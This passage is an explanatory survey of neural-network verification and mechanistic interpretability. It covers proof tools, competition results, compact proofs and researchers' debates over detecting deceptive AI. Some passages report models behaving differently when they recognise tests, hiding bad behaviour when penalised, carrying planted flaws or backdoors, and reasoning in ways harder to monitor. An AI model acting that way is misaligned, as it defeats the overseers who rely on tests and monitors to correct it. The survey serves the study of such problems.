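Neuro-symbolic systems pose a similar problem. The 60 groundings in the two-sum digit task all fit the training data, just as both explanations of the lamp detector fit every swap of a and b between ordinary photographs. Telling the candidates apart requires a case on which they disagree, such as the sum 5 + 5 for the groundings or a photograph of a sunlit wall with the lamp off for the detector.

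Restrictions can also narrow down the candidates. A designer can change what a system is able to learn by making its extractor read each digit separately. But when a researcher studying a network allows only linear maps, the network itself stays the same, so the restriction can rule out the right explanation if the network encodes its variables nonlinearly.

Researchers who study a trained network have an advantage over developers who know only a task's rules and training data, because they can run as many new experiments on the network as they like. But the developers can define all the candidate groundings in advance and sometimes prove that only one fits. Méloux and colleagues could search their candidates systematically only because their networks were tiny and they considered only logic gates. With a large network, researchers can test only the explanations that they or their software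 have come up with, so the only explanation that survives testing may still be wrong.

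## What can be proved about a network, and at what cost

Testing an explanation covers only the inputs that someone ran. A proof can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. A formal guarantee about a network f usually has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P

In the most common example, local robustness, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and P is that the network gives all of them the same label. A guarantee can also be about an average, for instance that a network answers at least 95% of the inputs in X correctly.

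### Bounding an output over a region

X is usually far too large to check one input at a time. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. Verification tools therefore calculate with ranges of values.

Take a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), f = h₁ + h₂

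The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know this wants to prove that it stays below 1.5. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so f is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the calculation doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ never both being large for the same x.

A tighter method replaces each curve with a straight line that never falls below it. Between −1 and 1, h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives f ≤ 1, which completes the proof. The tool could also split the region at zero. On each side, one of h₁ and h₂ is 0 and the other is at most 1, so f is at most 1.

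h₁ and h₂ are ReLU units, which are either on or off. For any given pattern of on and off, the whole network is linear and easy to check, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a property is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They tested their own method on networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools can often skip most of the patterns, because the bounds show that many units stay on or stay off throughout the region.

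### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), is the most recent report on the field's yearly competition. The best tools combined linear bounds with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four kinds of problem.

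| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| Two small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (ResNet) | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

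The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, so the region to check is small. The transformers are tiny by modern standards, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to enclose between straight lines. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a basic method could solve.

Verification tools can be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the designers had removed nearly all problems with a known counterexample from this benchmark, so it would rarely expose a tool that reports false proofs. Across the main track, the judges penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write it in two months.

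The competition does not yet require tools to output a proof that an independent program can check, the way Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Many of the tools also model the network with exact arithmetic. A real network rounds its numbers, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the model might fail in practice.

Even GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is hard to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to guarantee that GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the input's internal representation. For one size of change, the method certified 54% of cases with a safety factor of 1.5. Some certificates were false. Raising the factor to 2 eliminated the known failures but lowered the share certified to 40%. The researchers used samples to check whether the factor was large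 enough, so the result is closer to a careful test than to a proof.

Local robustness is also weak evidence against shortcuts. A lamp detector that relies on the brightness of the wall could be provably robust, because changing each pixel by one level doesn't make a dark wall bright. It would be more useful to prove that the answer never changes when the pixels showing the switches stay fixed and the wall takes any brightness. The wall then could not be the shortcut. But this proof would have to cover a much larger region of inputs, so the bounds would be looser, and the engineer would already have to suspect the wall.

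### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

Most verification tools require no knowledge of how a network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differed only in their random seed and, on average, were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

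The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. Given 3, 40, 41 and 10, a typical network puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and 23% on 40. The copying step then gives 41 the highest score.

A network has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run it on all of them and count the right answers. This proves the network's exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. The researchers wrote 101 other proof strategies that take less computation but guarantee a lower accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

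| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without a trick for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 30, 5. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 7, 7, 30, 5 and 12, 12, 30, 5. Each simpler input has the same largest and last numbers as the original, and at most one other different number. A computer therefore has far fewer cases to check, and it can reuse calculations between them. The guaranteed accuracy is lower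 than the true accuracy because the network can fail on a simpler input and still get the original right.

The proofs that need less computation go further and assume the worst about each part of the network separately. This can make the bound looser than necessary when the parts depend on the same variable. For example, suppose a score is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is always z, so its minimum is −1. The separate minimums are 0, which assumes y = 0, and −11, which assumes y = 1, so they give a bound of −11. The trick in the table moves the average effect of y from the second part to the first before taking minimums. The parts become 0 and z, so the bound is −1.

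The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Running every input assumes nothing, so it leaves one number for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs, while knowing the mechanism leaves far fewer. In this sense, a shorter proof shows more understanding, but only among proofs that guarantee the same accuracy, because the shortest proof of all guarantees an accuracy of at least 0% and requires no understanding.

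A more faithful explanation also tends to give a stronger guarantee. Some of the short proofs assume that a number's share of attention depends only on its size. Proofs of the same kind tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth.

### What a compact proof would reveal about a shortcut

A proof is a stricter test than an ablation, because it has to assume the worst values for whatever an explanation leaves out. The lamp detector whose score is 2 × wall + switches still gets every ordinary photograph right when the wall value is set to zero. But if the explanation leaves out the wall, a proof has to allow for a wall value that opposes the switches. The wall then outweighs the switches every time, so the proof can't guarantee an accuracy above 0%.

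A proof based on the wall would guarantee 100% accuracy on ordinary photographs, because in them the wall always matches the lamp and even the worst switch value can't outweigh the wall. Anyone who read a short proof of the detector's accuracy on these photographs would therefore see the shortcut, which the accuracy figure alone would not reveal.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) had already used them this way in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They studied small networks that learned to combine symmetries, such as reorderings of five objects. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee. A more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, though the proof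 was only about three times as fast as running the network on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to the MLP layer of networks that use the Pizza algorithm for clock arithmetic.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify the way small errors accumulate as a major obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Their networks calculate attention by multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product is very accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

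The actual errors stay small because they mostly don't reinforce each other. A proof has to justify this, and there may be no short justification. Suppose each layer of a network could at most double an error but typically leaves its size unchanged. After 20 layers, a proof that uses only the doubling limit has to allow for an error about a million times the original. One alternative is to multiply the matrices and measure the error directly, but the proof then saves less computation.

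### Estimating behaviour without a proof

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to replace the worst case with a reasoned estimate. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of the digits of π. Treating them as random suggests that a tenth of them are zeros, an estimate that anyone can revise if they find a pattern. A heuristic explanation of a network would likewise treat parts of the computation as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

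In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set itself a more specific goal. *Competing with sampling* describes it as estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random tests do with the same amount of computation. The centre hopes to do much better than random tests on rare failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Three million samples would be enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions in fact always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

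These explanations are meant for an algorithm to use in calculating the estimate, not for people to read. They could be as large as the network itself.

The main result so far is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from a known distribution of inputs and estimates the distribution of activations layer by layer. For instance, if the input to a ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, its average output can be calculated as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running any examples. Further terms account for departures from a normal distribution.

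For a network of width n and a small target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic as sampling. It did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for N samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

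All of these networks had random weights. Training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder. *Low probability estimation*, an earlier talk from 2025 by the centre's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods that use a network's internals beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare events in trained transformers with one to four layers.

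Full explanations are still limited to tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest model its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they tried and failed to explain one with 432. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director estimates a chance of about 10% that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

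### The difficulty of finding circuits

Finding an explanation can be as hard as proving that it holds. A network with 30 neurons has more than a billion subsets of neurons, and checking that one of them works for every input is a verification problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many versions of this search in multilayer perceptrons and proves that many are intractable in general, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Often the problem stays intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

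Some less ambitious searches are fast. One looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's answer on a given input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If neurons are removed from the full network one at a time in a fixed order, the remaining circuit stops working at some point. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten checks for a thousand neurons. The circuit just before that point meets both conditions, although it may contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

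These results, like that of Katz and colleagues, concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Verification is NP-complete, yet α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the competition's problems. The worst case matters more if someone has deliberately made a network hard to analyse. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant some behaviours in a network so that no feasible examination of the finished network will detect them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching all of training and recording structure as it forms.

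### From the stated property to the world

A proof covers only the property and inputs that someone specified. In the competition's drone problems, a controller has to keep a drone stable, and the designers modeled the drone's movement with a second neural network trained to approximate the physics. The 68 proofs that α,β-CROWN found are therefore about that approximation, and they may not apply if a real drone moves differently, for example in a gust of wind.

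Camera images pose a similar problem. Verification over learned concepts handles it with a trained extractor, while another benchmark, about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, uses a network that generates images. This network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, so an engineer can ask about every position in a range. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems in the benchmark, but its proofs cover only scenes that the generator can produce.

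Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making such assumptions explicit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

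The guarantee can be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

Suppose a specification requires that a car travelling at 15 metres per second always stop within 20 metres of starting to brake. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs about 16 metres, so the proof succeeds. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, it needs about 29 metres. A proof that assumes a coefficient of at least 0.7 is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the wet road.

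In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach. The most serious threats involve people, biology and whole societies, which are too complicated to model accurately, and nobody can measure their current state in enough detail to apply a proof. Specifying safety is also difficult. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* observes that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well, and says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

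Dickson's objection is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for a braking system, because engineers understand the physics of braking well and can test it. For such a narrow task, an explicit world model has an advantage over an unexplained network because engineers can read and check each of its assumptions. For example, they could measure the friction of a wet road and correct the model before anyone relied on the proof. But if the world model is itself a large neural network, they have to establish that its variables represent the right things, which is the grounding problem they started with.

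## Positions on whether mechanistic confidence is attainable

Researchers who accept the same evidence still disagree about how much confidence studying a network's internals can provide. Some expect to understand networks almost completely. Others think internal evidence will help but won't be reliable enough alone. Some think it is a mistake to explain large networks by their mechanisms at all. Others argue for designing systems from the start so that people can read their parts.

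Much of this debate is about deception rather than ordinary shortcuts. A model might behave well in tests because it has good aims or because it recognises the tests. As with a shortcut, the two explanations predict the same behaviour until conditions change.

### Understanding networks almost completely

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described a goal of giving models the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would very probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive people. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

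Amodei's best argument is that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. Progress had also been fast. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total. Finding a feature also doesn't explain how the network uses it.

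Anthropic had also tried a blind test, which most studies of trained models lack. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole, and other teams had to work out what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding as a research programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares current methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also argues that a safety method developers understand is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

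Gao proposes two ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its written explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs as well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient by scrambling everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind. Gao therefore recommends starting with weaker tests and making them stricter, and admits that full understanding might not be possible.

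One commenter on Gao's essay thinks mechanistic confidence is unattainable. No person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn it. Even well-supported answers, a more modest goal, are hard to get because networks often compensate when researchers change a component. Another commenter defends the ambitious interpretability programme because the alternatives are limited. If developers train a model against a signal of bad behaviour, it may learn to hide the signal, as an OpenAI model did when training penalised it for writing about cheating. If developers understood the cause of the behaviour, they could correct the cause instead.

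Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from this programme. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but over the past year it has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons Lindsey gives include the need to investigate real misbehaviour by current models. These reasons make other work urgent, but they don't show that full understanding is out of reach.

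Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire also offers a new argument for optimism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he argues that networks seem tangled but follow a logic that researchers have misread. For example, one neuron in an early image classifier responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata contends that it detects a V shape found in both, so it isn't evidence that networks are hopelessly complex.

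Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. The V-shape explanation can be tested, since the neuron should also respond to the same shape in other objects. But even if Cammarata is right about this neuron, it is little evidence of how many others have such a simple explanation.

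### Internal evidence as one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock arithmetic, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that people who hold this view judge behavioural tests by a standard that internal methods don't meet either. Models can fake good behaviour, but researchers can also miss or misread what is inside them. Proving that a network contains no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because one could be in a part that researchers haven't understood.

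Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, and doubts that internal or behavioural methods will reach it for AI far more capable than people without breakthroughs, perhaps by AI researchers. Internal evidence is still worth having if its errors differ from those of other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 40%. Only 8% get past both if the errors are independent, but 20% do if the internal check catches only models that the tests already catch. Reaching 99.9% would take five independent checks that each miss 20%.

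Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where it announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts and used the difference in its activations as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction during testing, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

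A behavioural test gave a false result, and an internal method partly corrected it without anyone understanding the whole mechanism. The 8% figure isn't an exact measure of the hidden problem, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers who use this method also have to check that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of changing the activations.

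The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how accurately a few features could reproduce a network's activations. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing whether a classifier built from a few readable features would work better than an ordinary probe on out-of-distribution data. The team had predicted that it would, but it mostly didn't. Features that people can name may therefore still be shortcut features. The team did find the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

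The team now recommends measuring progress on practical tasks, such as uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Success on these tasks can also be misleading. For example, a lie detector might do well by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

Some researchers worry that this approach will discourage deeper science. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter notes that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical uses of their theories before developing them. Another answers that most progress comes from smaller steps. The DeepMind team thinks an additional researcher would usually achieve more on practical tasks, though it doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

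### The case against mechanistic explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the goal of understanding models through their mechanisms. They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict from large-scale patterns instead of following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a compression of at least a billion to one. They argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

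They quote a 2018 interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the same point about recognising pedestrians. If simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is their strongest argument, and it is consistent with the results from the simplified bracket-matching models, which agreed with the original on familiar patterns but not on new ones.

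They also point to the field's record. Some heat maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned. One neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. A study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

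The argument from size is weaker against narrow claims. A complete account of how a network diagnoses pneumonia may be too long for anyone to read, but an engineer may only need to know that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the scanner. The evidence for this could also be too long to read, as long as a computer can check it. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines that prove Fermat's Last Theorem to trust them. However, a comparable proof about a large trained network is far beyond current methods.

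In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts disputes the claim that the field has a poor record. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new attribution method to find the best image classifier of its time. Later discoveries about the internals of transformers led to better designs for language and image models. These examples show that looking inside networks can help people build them, but not that anyone can explain a large model well enough to predict its behaviour in unusual cases.

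Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying internals through representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is such a pattern, so the success of that intervention supports representation engineering at least as much as it supports the study of circuits. But representation engineering also simplifies the model and can miss unusual cases. Barez and colleagues report that directions found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

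### Systems built to be legible

Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by training networks in ways that make them easier to interpret. Gao and other researchers at OpenAI train language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This restriction pushes the network towards small circuits, whereas ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its computations separate.

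Gao compares the results with a well-known GPT-2 circuit for sentences about two people, which researchers found in 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and the researchers left the MLP layers unexplained. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao reports that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

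The test of these circuits was also somewhat stricter. To check that a circuit is sufficient for a task, researchers replace the activations outside it with averages. Averages over sentences from the same task still contain what those sentences have in common, which can help the circuit. The OpenAI researchers averaged over all kinds of training text instead, so the replacements contained less information about the task. But neurons chosen at random from the whole model were much harder to interpret than those in the circuits, so the model as a whole is still far from interpretable.

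Another problem is that such methods take too many resources to use on the most capable models. The DeepMind team sees no sign that this will change, and Gao accepts that this one can't scale that far. Gao's answer is that researchers would learn how to build a readable GPT-2 from a fully readable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. Researchers might also train a sparse model to match a larger one on a narrow range of inputs, but that would again raise the question of whether two models that give the same answers compute them in the same way.

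Concept-based models pass every answer through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. But those concepts may not mean what their names suggest, as the reasoning shortcuts showed. Designers can reduce this risk by labelling concepts or choosing tasks that allow only one grounding. An explicit world model, of the kind proposed for guaranteed safe AI, would let engineers check each assumption. These remedies work best for narrow tasks whose concepts people can list in advance.

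### False confidence from partial understanding

Barez and colleagues think the most insidious risk of interpretability is that it will make people trust a model they shouldn't. In one of their hypothetical cases, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safe. But a feature the team skipped because its description seemed harmless could still contribute to deception. A team checking a diagnostic model could likewise skip a feature for streaks in an image because it didn't look relevant to the diagnosis.

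Repairs can also create false confidence. If developers remove a circuit and the unwanted behaviour stops, a backup pathway may later produce it again. Studying a simpler stand-in for a network can do the same, because the original may contain a mechanism that the stand-in lacks.

Careful work can be incomplete even when the networks are tiny and the mathematics behind the task is well understood. Researchers who studied networks that combine symmetries proposed one algorithm, and others later argued for a different one. A third group found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one.

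Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined. "We found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores" is a much weaker claim than "there is no deception circuit". They also sort current research into six programmes and rate how well each scales to large models and how well it would withstand a model that tries to deceive it:

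| Programme | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without full understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole mechanism | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour during training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | High | Low |
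| Automated | Use AI to find and explain mechanisms | Medium | Low |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but no programme rates high on both. Supporters of ambitious work remain hopeful partly because automation might eventually make it practical. Automation can also spread errors, because an AI system that misreads one kind of feature may misread it everywhere. It is still unclear how much such systems gain from access to internals. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents investigating a model did not clearly benefit from current mechanistic tools.

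### Whether reliable heuristics count as reasoning correctly

Confidence that a model reasons correctly also depends on what correct reasoning requires. On a strict view, a reasoner must apply one general rule in the same way regardless of subject. Someone who understands "north of", for example, should handle it equally well for cities and paintings. By this standard, the partial rules that Llama 3 8B uses for arithmetic would not count as correct reasoning, even when they give the right answer.

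People often fail this standard too. Studdiford and Lupyan asked people about scenes such as "Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around." Chicago is still north of Ali, but people were right only 64% of the time about distant places like this and 58% about nearby objects such as a painting. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite earlier research in which people who could explain the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for odd.

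To see what produces such errors in language models, Studdiford and Lupyan looked for neurons that respond mainly to a scene's content and neurons that respond mainly to its structure, and found both. When they disturbed the neurons' activity, they found that the content neurons were much more important for making a model's answers resemble people's. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

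The evidence about people is less direct because nobody changed the activity of their neurons. As Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge, people may also know an abstract rule and sometimes fail to apply it. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than the people in the study but matched people's answers less closely than some weaker models did, so pattern matching may explain the errors that models share with people better than it explains the best models' successes.

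A less strict standard would accept heuristics if there is good reason to expect them to work on all the inputs that matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 meets this standard as long as the model's estimate is close enough. Nobody has given a similar reason for Llama's collection of rules. A diagnosis based on the scanner fails the standard if the hospital might change its equipment. This standard seems better for mechanistic confidence because it requires a reason to trust untested answers without requiring a model to be more consistent than people are.

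Comparing a model with people can help us decide how many errors to accept, but equal error rates don't imply equal risks. People can plan for many human weaknesses because they know about them. A network that makes fewer mistakes on average than people do might make all of them in one hospital.

Judging a mechanism also requires choosing how to describe it. Barez and colleagues note that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" can reflect the researcher's way of dividing up the world. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want the field to examine its assumptions, concepts and explanatory strategies as well as its models. The choice of description affects what people can conclude. "The network adds the numbers" may be true of both the Clock and the Pizza, but an engineer couldn't tell from it whether an internal value is safe to reuse.

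### Where the positions part

Supporters of full understanding want to explain nearly everything in a model, because whatever is left could contain a hidden mechanism. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one commenter suggests that 99.9% would be enough, because developers could run only the part of the model they understood and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception it contained. Another replies that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. A further objection is that the "understood" part might still carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, or behave unexpectedly when many sensible-looking heuristics combine.

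The percentage of a model that has been explained is also hard to interpret without knowing what is missing. As with the actors' names planted in film reviews, an explanation can match a model almost everywhere and still leave out the entire shortcut. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases. It also suggests that an engineer with a particular worry should care less about how much of the model is explained than about whether the explanation covers that worry. Nobody can check this for a danger they haven't thought of, so the case for explaining nearly everything is stronger there. Other researchers worry that even a complete explanation may not be the only one that fits.

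Amodei and Nanda seem to disagree partly because they tolerate different error rates. A scan that found 90% of a model's problems would achieve Anthropic's goal of detecting most of them but fall far short of Nanda's 99.9%. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release AI services that meet carefully defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. A system that controls a car needs stronger evidence than a film-review classifier.

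Few of these researchers expect internal evidence to be enough on its own. Amodei wants to use scans together with training, Nanda wants several layers of safeguards, and Barez and colleagues recommend adding behavioural tests, deliberate attacks and, where possible, formal verification. Supplementing internal evidence becomes harder when the other evidence gets worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, developers will have to rely more on internal evidence, even if it has not become more reliable.
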